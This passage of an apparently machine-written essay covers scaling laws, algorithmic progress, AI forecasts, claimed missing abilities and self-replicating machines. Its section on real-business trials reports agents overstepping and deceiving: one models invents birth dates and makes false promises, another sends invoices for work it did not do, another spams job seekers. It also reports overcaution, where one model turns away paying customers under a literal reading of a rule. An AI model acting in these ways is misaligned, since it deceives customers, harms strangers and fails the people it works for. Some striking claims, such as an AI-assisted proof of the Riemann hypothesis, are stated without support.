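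The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget between weights and text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the derivation: write D in terms of the budget and N, differentiate the loss with respect to N, and set the result to zero. The best split is the one where

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β,

which means that one per cent more weights would reduce the loss exactly as much as one per cent more text. Because α and β are similar, weights and text should grow at roughly the same rate. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), earlier flagship models such as GPT-3 had only one or two. Developers could therefore improve their models considerably without faster chips or a new kind of network, simply by knowing how to spend what they had.

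These numbers are uncertain. For Chinchilla's computing budget, the formula gave a best size of 40 billion weights, but the team chose 70 billion after also estimating the size in other ways. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula by fitting it to small training runs and predicting the results of larger ones, which used up to 50 times as much computation. The predictions got worse as the gap widened, and the example above extrapolates 100-fold.

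Dertouzos's remark about speed holds for fixed programs, but scaling laws show that it doesn't hold for programs that learn. A faster chip only makes a fixed program finish sooner, so the shopping bots of 1999 would fail to find the carpet cleaner on any computer. A learning program can use the extra speed to train a larger network on more text, which reliably improves its predictions.

Faster computers were also indispensable. Even with the complete design for Chinchilla, Dertouzos's laboratory could not have trained it in 2000. Training took nearly 6 × 10²³ operations. The fastest supercomputer at the end of that year, IBM's ASCI White, managed about 4.9 trillion a second on the standard test, so it would have needed some 3,800 years.

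### Dividing the credit

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to try to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over the whole period, it fell by a factor of about 22,000. But the computation that developers used rose by a factor of around ten million, and Ho and colleagues concluded that this contributed more to progress than better methods did. On a logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling equally, computing power accounts for about 62 per cent of the combined gain.

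The factor of 22,000 is hard to trace to specific inventions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a total saving of a factor of 21.7 compared with an LSTM, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9.

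Gundlach and colleagues found much of the unexplained progress by comparing networks of different sizes. To reach an easy target, their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. By extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a reduction in computation of about 3,360 times. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of text contributed another 3.7. The largest LSTM they trained had only about 20 million weights, so the factor of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation.

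Even the transformer may not be a breakthrough in the strict sense, if the estimate that an LSTM needs 352 times as much computing is roughly right. The computing used for notable models grew an estimated 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a 352-fold increase takes a little over four years. Without transformers, the same abilities might therefore have arrived four or more years later, since the gap widens as models grow. Developers would also have needed a way to spread an LSTM's work over many chips, a problem that a count of operations leaves out.

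Their results also show why nobody can divide the credit neatly between better designs and bigger computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A new design saves a factor of only 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, but 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If a developer adopts the design and then builds far bigger computers, most of the fourfold saving depends on both, so crediting it to either is arbitrary. The measured gain also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

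Estimates of the gains from better methods often include gains from better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published methods and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better model design made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They warn against concluding that design hardly mattered. Much of the work on design went into stopping very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't show, and large models may be less sensitive to the quality of their text.

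The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge of the subject into programs, only to be outperformed by general methods of search and learning that used more computing power. In language, the Cyc project paid people from 1984 to write down what became millions of common-sense facts, but models that learned from raw text overtook it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people still do much of the designing. Image networks, for instance, do well partly because somebody built in the assumption that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton's lesson is that the ideas that last are those that keep producing gains as computers improve, as the transformer has, so progress still depended on ideas as well as computing power.

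### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published losses for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5. These losses measure how well each model predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code after its first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that tracking this process is the key to understanding progress.

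Two days later the independent evaluator METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, in which Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. It was falling by about 2 per cent a year and is now falling by about 14 per cent.

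Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During those years, OpenAI's models learned to solve hard mathematical problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of ability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, by then at Anthropic, published that company's own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this kind of loss does not account for reinforcement learning.

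Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of AI ability around the time reasoning models appeared. The pace did not change on the fourth, which is based on a test that allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Developers had not been training models for such conditions. This suggests that the improvement came from a new way of training and using models, and that it was greater under the conditions developers trained for.

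The cause of the sudden fall in 2026 is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then solved the problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. AI's growing share of the research may also have contributed. Some of the fall could be an artefact, since the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, and two general indexes of ability show no matching break. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less distinctly.

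Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a plot of the same losses against the computation used to train each model. Without that plot, the record shows that prediction is improving quickly, but not how much of the improvement comes from bigger training runs and how much from better ideas.

### Forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec based his forecasts on a comparison between the eye and robot vision. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he reasoned as follows:

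1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. Matching the whole brain should therefore take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and they did. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for about $1,600 performs some 80 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, and several times as many at lower precision. These operations aren't quite the same as the ones in his forecast, but the forecast was excellent for one made 24 years ahead. His predictions about robots were much less accurate. In a book published around the same time, he expected general-purpose robots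 with the minds of lizards by 2010 and of mice by 2020, but neither became a household product.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this by about 2019. The best graphics cards at around that price were then about 200 to 1,500 times too slow, depending on the numerical precision used. Yet his forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 looks good. Models had passed short versions of the test by 2025, although a bet he made in 2002 requires two-hour interviews.

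Both men were right that abilities would follow computing power, though they expected a different route, and Kurzweil was closer on the date than most experts of the time. Kurzweil thought engineers would get the software largely by scanning brains and copying how they work. Hardly anyone in 1999 expected it to come from predicting the next word of web pages. The two men's estimates of the brain's computing power don't explain the timing either. A language model needs most of its computing power for training, which neither estimate covered, and training takes huge data centres rather than a $1,000 machine.

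John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, took the opposite view in a set of questions and answers on his website. He thought human-level intelligence required fundamental new ideas, so nobody could predict when it would come. He believed the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only people had known how to program them.

McCarthy was right that new ideas were necessary and that nobody could predict when they would come. If he meant that researchers first had to understand intelligence, he was wrong about the abilities that machines now have. Developers had to understand how to train networks, but they built language models without a theory of reasoning or common sense, and interpretability researchers are still trying to find out how the models work. His remark about old computers could still be true, since nobody has ruled out a program clever enough to run on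 such limited hardware. But nobody has written one, and the method that worked needed more powerful computers than McCarthy thought necessary.

### From "not in sight" to "not soon"

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard, who was in London, read a report of the speech. He later said that he saw how it might be done soon afterwards, while waiting at a traffic light on Southampton Row. If a neutron split an atom and the atom released two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom. After 80 rounds of doubling, the reaction would reach about 10²⁴ atoms.

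The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have used this story as a warning against trusting experts who can see no way to build intelligent machines. It shows that a breakthrough experts can't foresee may still come soon, but also that an idea can arrive long before anyone can use it. Szilard did not know which element would work, and spent years on wrong ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not find the evidence that uranium splits until December 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later. Someone who had watched the field closely after 1933 would have had several years of warning.

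Generalising from the Rutherford story is also open to objection, because people retell it for how badly and quickly he was wrong. They rarely retell cases in which experts saw no way of doing something and nobody found one for decades. In 1950 nobody could see how to reverse human ageing, and nobody has found a way since. Enthusiasts have made bad forecasts too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. We would need a fair sample of cases in which experts saw no way to build a technology, rather than a few anecdotes, to judge how much their failure to see one tells us.

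A rough calculation shows what the sample would have to measure. Suppose that we start out thinking a technology is as likely as not to arrive within 25 years. Suppose also that experts can already see 60 per cent of the technologies that will arrive in that time, and think they can see 5 per cent of those that won't. If they see nothing, the chance that it will arrive is

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30 per cent.

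These numbers are invented, but they show how the inference works. The experts' report is evidence for "not soon", and the better the experts are at foreseeing new technologies, the stronger that evidence is. If they can foresee only 20 per cent of the technologies that will arrive, their report lowers the chance of "soon" only from 50 to 46 per cent.

Machine-learning researchers can be expected to foresee rather little. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with computing power may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers can already have it without knowing its value. Bengio's network was like this in 2000. Dertouzos's report that nothing was in sight therefore deserved much less weight than the same report from a bridge engineer. But the experts' poor foresight was no reason to expect intelligent machines soon either, because discounting their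 reports can only move the estimate back towards 50 per cent, not above it.

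## Which advances are still said to be missing

Dertouzos reported that nothing in sight would make machines intelligent. Today's sceptics usually name an ability that present systems lack, and often propose a method that might supply it. Their claims are easier to test than his, because somebody can implement the proposed method, or achieve the ability without it.

### What researchers think of present methods

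The best-known survey on the question appeared in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest scholarly society. It asked how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Of the 475 participants, 67 per cent were academics and 53 per cent were in North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* points out that only 19 per cent worked for companies. The report, written by 24 senior researchers, named several gaps: long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world.

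This is a baseline for the winter of 2024–25, when reasoning models were a few months old. It is also hard to know what respondents counted as scaling. An agent that writes, runs and corrects programs combines a language model, reinforcement learning and an ordinary computer. All three existed in 2024, but a respondent might still call the combination a new approach. That respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and been right by their own definition, even if no breakthrough was needed.

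Prominent researchers disagree about how much is missing. Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, has said for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Richard Sutton agrees, but for a different reason. He called language models a dead end in a September 2025 interview because they imitate what people write instead of pursuing goals and learning from the results. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake models trained on human text, although supporters of scaling often quote his essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

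Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as it would go. He thought scaling might be enough, but suspected that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. That August he said that GPT-5 still lacked something important because it did not keep learning while people used it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February 2026 that he still held the view he wrote down in 2017 that computing power, data and a few simple training objectives matter far more than clever methods.

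Ilya Sutskever and François Chollet have changed their views in opposite directions. Sutskever was a leading advocate of scaling, and in 2023 he argued that predicting the next word could take a model beyond human ability. By November 2025 he thought the "age of scaling" had ended. He expected scaling to keep improving models, but said something important would still be missing because they generalise much worse than people. In 2025 Chollet, long a leading sceptic, cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, after models began to adapt to new puzzles while solving them.

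All these remarks predate GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games. Chollet's foundation has already had to revise its account of what is missing. The foreword that he and Mike Knoop wrote for ARC Prize (2025) in January of that year was headlined "New ideas still needed". In its December results, ARC Prize (2025) ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models, but said that AGI still required new ideas. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 then rose from 24 to 91 per cent in a year. Frieder, whose entry scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. One choice was to shrink a model of 176 billion weights, partly by storing much of it at three bits per number, so it would run on four modest graphics cards. This was skilful engineering and required no new kind of learning.

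### Predicting the physical world

LeCun thinks a machine needs a model of how the physical world behaves, so that it can predict what an action will do before it acts. A four-year-old knows that a cup pushed off a table will fall, and most people learn this without reading about it. Developers can train a network to predict video, but most of what happens in a video is unpredictable and unimportant. A network that draws the next second of a street scene must predict the position of every leaf. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene instead of the picture.

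An encoder, E, turns an image into a list of numbers. A predictor, P, takes that list and a proposed action and estimates the list for a later image. Training reduces the difference between the estimate and the truth:

error = ‖P(E(now), action) − E(later)‖

The encoder can omit the leaves, since leaving out unpredictable details reduces the error. It could also reduce the error to zero by turning every image into the same list, which would be useless. Engineers prevent this collapse in several ways, such as calculating E(later) with a copy of the encoder that changes slowly.

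A robot can then plan as follows:

1. The software encodes the current camera image and a photograph of the goal, such as a cup standing on a plate.
2. It runs hundreds of short sequences of arm movements through the predictor.
3. It picks the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the encoded goal.
4. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new image and starts again.

Meta tested this in June 2025 with its V-JEPA 2 system. Meta trained the encoder on more than a million hours of video and the predictor on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, the system picked up a cup or a box and put it in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. It took about 16 seconds to choose each movement. Planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chip maker Nvidia, took about four minutes per movement and worked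 less well.

The AAAI (2025) survey report argues that an agent cannot learn how to act by only watching video. This is strictly true of V-JEPA 2, which could not control an arm until it had seen recordings of arms under control. But it needed only 62 hours of those recordings, compared with a million hours of video, so it seems to have learned mostly from watching video.

The experiment supports LeCun's view that predicting summaries is more efficient, but not his stronger view that intelligence is impossible without it. Moving a cup across a table is much easier than tidying a kitchen. Predicting summaries also doesn't guarantee that a network has the right physics. In the orbit experiments, that depended on details of the network's design. A robot that coped with unfamiliar kitchens using only a language model trained on images and actions would be strong evidence against LeCun. If such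 robots keep failing while JEPA systems improve, his idea will look like a true breakthrough that had already been published but needed more computing power, like Bengio's network in 2000.

The ordinary sense of "intelligent" includes some physical common sense. Someone who couldn't foresee that a tower of plates would topple would seem to lack part of what the word means. But people who use the word have no view on how a mind makes such predictions, so a system that predicted correctly by generating every visual detail of the scene would meet this standard equally well.

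### Hands and touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that hands are the hard part of building robots. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He gave his reasons in a September 2025 essay. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. In one experiment, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, although she could see it clearly. Companies that train humanoid robots on videos of people at work therefore leave out much of the information those people were using.

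Brooks also points out that networks learned to handle speech and images after engineers had spent decades perfecting microphones and cameras, and that they had huge collections of recordings to learn from. Nobody has a comparable collection of touch data, or an agreed way to record it.

Progress so far has come from familiar methods. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that practice with reinforcement learning had more than doubled the rate at which its robots completed some difficult jobs, such as making espresso. In January 2026 Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in one run of about four minutes. The robot had touch sensors in its fingertips, which is some support for Brooks. Both companies reported their own results, in settings they chose, and neither result shows how the robots would handle unfamiliar objects. A robot that used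 only cameras and still matched people at sewing on buttons or finding keys in a bag would prove Brooks wrong about touch. If he is right, robots still need better sensors and the data to go with them, and it isn't clear that either requires a new principle.

AAAI describes a school of thought which holds that intelligence emerges only when a body interacts with a real environment. An agent that can act can test its guesses about causes, whereas one that only observes usually learns which things tend to occur together. Of the survey respondents who answered the questions on this topic, 75 per cent agreed that a body is important for the future of AI research. But only 31 per cent of the sample chose to answer them, and people who work on robots were presumably more likely to do so. According to the AAAI chapter, having a body is enough to let an agent test causes but is "not strictly necessary",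 and there is no intrinsic obstacle to building robots with human ability.

An agent without a body can also run experiments, such as changing a line of code to see which test fails or pressing a key in an unfamiliar game. So the argument is for being able to act, which does not require limbs. Dexterity matters a great deal to what machines can do in the economy, but very little to whether they are intelligent in the ordinary sense. Stephen Hawking lost almost all use of his hands, and nobody thought him any less intelligent for it.

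### Explicit symbols

A line of code that multiplies two numbers works for numbers of any length. A network trained on examples of multiplication may do well on short numbers and badly on long ones, because it may not have learned the general rule. Gary Marcus has argued since 2001 that networks must therefore be combined with explicit symbols and rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. The Decoder reports that many researchers in the AAAI survey agreed, with about 60 per cent saying that human-like reasoning would need systems in which at least half the methods were symbolic.

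Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, approached the question from the other side by leaving out neural networks altogether. Their program, AlexNot, looks for a short program that turns the input grids of an ARC puzzle into the output grids. It scores each candidate roughly by

total length = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs.

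The program with the lowest total of length and corrections tends to be one that encodes the rule, because a program that just lists the right answers is very long, and a very short one that ignores the pattern needs many corrections. AlexNot varies and recombines promising candidates, and its built-in routines suggest likely patterns such as symmetry.

It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won in 2025, the combination scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. The neural system had scored 24 per cent in the contest itself, but on different hidden puzzles, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Case and Danger don't want a return to purely symbolic methods, and the 2026 results provide no reason for one. Faisal reports that a network of only 76 million weights, trained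 from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard.

Frieder's entry scored much higher because it used a language model that writes a program for each puzzle and tests it on the examples. The network supplies the guesses and the computer applies the rule exactly. Marcus has reasonably counted systems of this kind as a vindication. But engineers built them by giving a language model the use of a computer, and did not have to build a symbolic reasoner into the network, as many people had understood the proposal to mean. GPT-6 Astra's written lists of a game's rules are also symbols, in a notation the model devised itself.

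Symbols do help, and combining them with networks has required engineering more than a breakthrough. A network that did equally well without code or written working would show that symbols aren't necessary. To call someone intelligent, we require that they can reason, regardless of whether their brain stores rules as sentences or in some other form.

### Work that goes on for days

Employers want people who can work unsupervised. In late 2024, when Andon Labs began testing whether language models could run a simulated vending-machine business, none could carry out a long series of actions. One, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to contact the FBI after concluding that its bank account had been hacked. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline in May 2025, and that by the end of that year the best models could run a real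 vending machine at a profit. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, finishing a simulated year with an average bank balance of $15,515, compared with $11,182 for Claude Opus 5.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, requires models to think of a business and find buyers in the real world, whereas a simulated vending machine comes with customers. Three models started five businesses each, and all fifteen lost money. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a web host, a browser and e-mail. Faisal (2026) lists the main rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*: businesses could not approach customers unsolicited, had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and could not sell anything a customer could get just by asking a chatbot.

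| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, and Astra ranked first because it spent the least. Astra interpreted the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, and it would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Claude's most expensive venture printed funeral programmes at a day's notice. It took $338 from two sales but lost $503, so it must have spent about $841. Gemini needed the least human help, but twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have.

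The trial is a weaker test of competence than the totals suggest. It lasted 77 hours, and many sound businesses run by people lose money in their first three days. No human entrepreneurs took part under the same rules. The closest comparison is the share of advertisement clicks that led to a purchase, which was 1.7 per cent for Claude and is about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. Andon Labs concluded that the models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. The models' behaviour is better evidence than their losses, since turning away a willing customer is bad judgement however long the trial lasts.

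Models behaved far worse in a similar trial in September, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible, but none earned anything in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431, mostly for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam, and Muse was inactive for more than 40 hours in a row. The models used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 on other things. Andon Labs' stricter rules and newer models may explain part of the difference.

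It is tempting to treat long-run failure as an accumulation of small slips, which better checking would cure. GPT-6 Astra's published figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. If it failed at a constant rate per minute, its success rate of 80 per cent on 70-minute jobs would fall to 50 per cent at

70 × ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8 ≈ 217 minutes,

or about three and a half hours, well short of the 12 hours that Huxiu reported. Astra therefore copes with long jobs better than its record on short ones would suggest, and some jobs must defeat it for reasons that have little to do with length. Those might include a misread instruction or a poor sense of what customers want.

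Andon Labs' two-year record suggests that further gradual improvement could be enough, since each generation of models did better and no single invention accounts for the change. The evidence would be stronger if later models made steady profits in months-long trials against people competing under the same rules. If profits stalled while simulation scores kept rising, something like continual learning would look necessary. Losing $1,000 on an internet business doesn't show that a system is unintelligent, since plenty of clever people would do the same. An absent-minded professor who can't be trusted with the rent is still intelligent, but we expect her to manage most of an ordinary day without supervision.

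### New ideas

ARC Prize now identifies invention as the missing ability. Faisal reports that it is developing ARC-AGI-4 to test tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones, and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. The organisers accept that leading models can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. They cite OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and the proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. People had posed both problems long before.

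The line between solving a problem and inventing an idea is not sharp. Around 1830 Évariste Galois took up a question that mathematicians had already stated clearly, namely which polynomial equations have solutions that can be written using roots and ordinary arithmetic. He answered it by developing the notion of a group, which proved useful throughout mathematics and physics. A proof of a famous conjecture might contain an idea of that kind or be a very long combination of known techniques. Mathematicians find out by trying to use its methods elsewhere, which usually takes years.

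Invention is hard to test directly because whoever designs a puzzle knows a solution, so the idea can be new only to the player. Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people had written by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Keeping every later hint out of the training text and the questions would be difficult. Success would be excellent evidence that present methods can invent, but failure would be weaker evidence that they can't, because the surviving text from before 1911 is a small fraction of what developers now use, and because almost no physicist alive in 1911 arrived at the theory either.

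For the same reason, the ordinary sense of "intelligent" cannot require invention on this scale. It does require some everyday ingenuity, such as using a coin as a screwdriver. Astra's private notation for each game is about that ingenious. Nobody knows whether invention on the larger scale needs a breakthrough, and there are no ARC-AGI-4 scores yet to discuss.

### An argument that no method will work

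The objections so far all allow that somebody might supply what is missing. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, deny this. They argue that existing mathematics cannot produce even the intelligence of an insect, whatever engineers do with it. Their standard comes from Brooks, who wanted robots that could move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to maintain life and reproduce. The argument runs like this:

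1. An intelligent agent must cope with an open environment, such as a meadow or a city street.
2. Complex systems dominate such environments. The variables needed to describe a complex system change over time, as when a child learns to swim. Its parts behave differently in different contexts. It is also "non-ergodic", which means, roughly, that however long we watch it, we will not find stable frequencies.
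3. Whatever engineers build, they build from a mathematical model, which is either deterministic or statistical. This includes neural networks.
4. A deterministic model needs a fixed set of variables, and a complex system does not keep to one.
5. A statistical model needs representative samples, and a non-ergodic process does not supply them.

Therefore no machine that engineers build can cope with an open environment, so none can be intelligent.

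Landgrebe and Smith are right that past data are a poor guide to a world that keeps changing, and many failures of AI come from that. But their conclusion doesn't follow. Their premises show at most that no model of an open environment is exact and permanent, and an agent only needs one that is good enough for long enough to act on. They mention weather forecasts as models that are never accurate over longer periods, yet a farmer can use tomorrow's forecast to decide when to cut hay, and get a new one the next day. Bees also manage without an exact model of a meadow. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a bee, unlike a computer, is itself a complex system. They would then need to show that only a complex system can cope with another one, which they assume without showing it.

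The fourth premise also understates what a fixed set of variables can express. English needed no new letters to describe the telephone. A language model's list of tokens is also fixed, yet the model can process a description of a machine that nobody had thought of when its training ended.

The argument can be tested because Landgrebe and Smith drew a prediction from it. They wrote that since people are complex systems, recordings of conversations can never be adequate training data, and that a machine that keeps up spontaneous human conversation for long is "unreachable". The Finnish imitation games, some well over an hour long, count against this. A defender can point out that the prediction allowed for success in some conversations and failure in a later one, but then no number of good conversations could count against it.

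Landgrebe and Smith's own example of an agent in an open environment is a self-driving car. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Brooks quotes the robotaxi company Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with no working lights that Saturday. The cars also sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that replies came late, and stationary taxis blocked some streets. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that the trouble came when circumstances changed, as they would expect. But they also argue that engineers cannot build such a car at all, and the cars got through thousands of those junctions.

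No robot finds its own energy, repairs itself and produces offspring in a meadow, so if we take Brooks's standard literally, Landgrebe and Smith have not yet been proved wrong. But ordinary speakers don't apply that standard to people. A childless scholar who relies on nurses for every meal fails it completely and may still be very intelligent.

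## Machines that reproduce themselves

A bacterium meets the reproduction requirement in Brooks's standard, which the childless scholar fails. In warm broth *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes, but people don't ordinarily call it intelligent. Joy feared intelligent robots that could copy themselves, but a machine could have either ability without the other.

A machine reproduces itself if it makes a working copy that can make further copies. The mathematician John Kemeny remarked in 1955 that no machine can do this out of nothing, "but neither can a human being" (quoted in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, 1982). Everything that reproduces draws on its surroundings, and the more they supply, the smaller the achievement. In the NASA study's extreme example, a robot only has to put a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. That might count as reproduction,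 but whoever built the second robot did nearly all the work.

People who talk about AI copying itself may mean any of four things:

| Kind | What the system does | What its surroundings supply |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a file | Duplicates its own program or weights | Storage and a working computer |
| Running a copy | Installs the duplicate and gets it working | A second computer with suitable chips |
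| Sustaining a copy | Keeps it running for months without human help | Electricity, and computers that other people build and repair |
| Building hardware | Makes new computers, robots and power plants | Raw materials and sunlight or fuel |

### Replication without intelligence

In 1953 the scientist Nils Aall Barricelli began experimenting with self-copying numbers on a computer in Princeton. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes his world as a row of squares, each empty or holding a whole number. Under the simplest rules, which he had tried out on graph paper, a 3 appeared again three squares away at the next step. If two numbers were due to land in the same square, a different number replaced both. Barricelli complained that such numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He then let a number reproduce only with the help of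 another number nearby, and groups of cooperating numbers emerged that could repair themselves and evolve, though each number still only followed a rule.

Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, are equally simple. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by Slammer, a worm only 376 bytes long, at first doubled every 8.5 seconds.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares how much information replication and intelligence require. The simplest software replicators take between 16 and 808 bits to describe, depending on the definition. Human DNA holds about 6 billion bits, or perhaps fewer than 100 million without repeats and non-coding stretches. Most estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bits. Freitas and Merkle concluded that replication is much simpler than intelligence, and that engineers would probably build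 multi-purpose replicators long before they built an AI.

They were right about software, since worms were spreading in the 1980s. With hardware, the order has been reversed. AI systems prove famous conjectures, but no machine makes itself out of raw materials. A count of bits measures the length of the instructions, not how hard it is to get the equipment that carries them out. A bacterium's DNA, for example, needs an existing cell to carry out its instructions.

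Intelligence does not supply the equipment a machine would need to build a copy of itself. An engineer alone on an island might know everything about computers and still be unable to make one, and a highly intelligent program in a data centre is in much the same position.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Some people used to argue that machines could not reproduce, because a machine would need a description of itself to build a copy. Since the description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

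John von Neumann had found the way out by 1948. His machine has four parts:

- A is a constructor, which can build any machine from a description and a stock of parts.
- B is a copier, which duplicates a description mark by mark without acting on it.
- C is a controller, which switches the constructor and the copier on and off.
- f(A + B + C) is a tape that describes the constructor, the copier and the controller.

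In the account that Freitas and Merkle give, it reproduces like this:

1. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second tape.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the tape as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
3. The machine attaches the second tape to the new parts.

There was one (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C), and now there are two. The machine has used the tape twice, once as instructions and once as marks to copy. The tape never needs to describe itself, because the copier can duplicate it without knowing what it means, and so the regress does not start. An English sentence can do the same trick:

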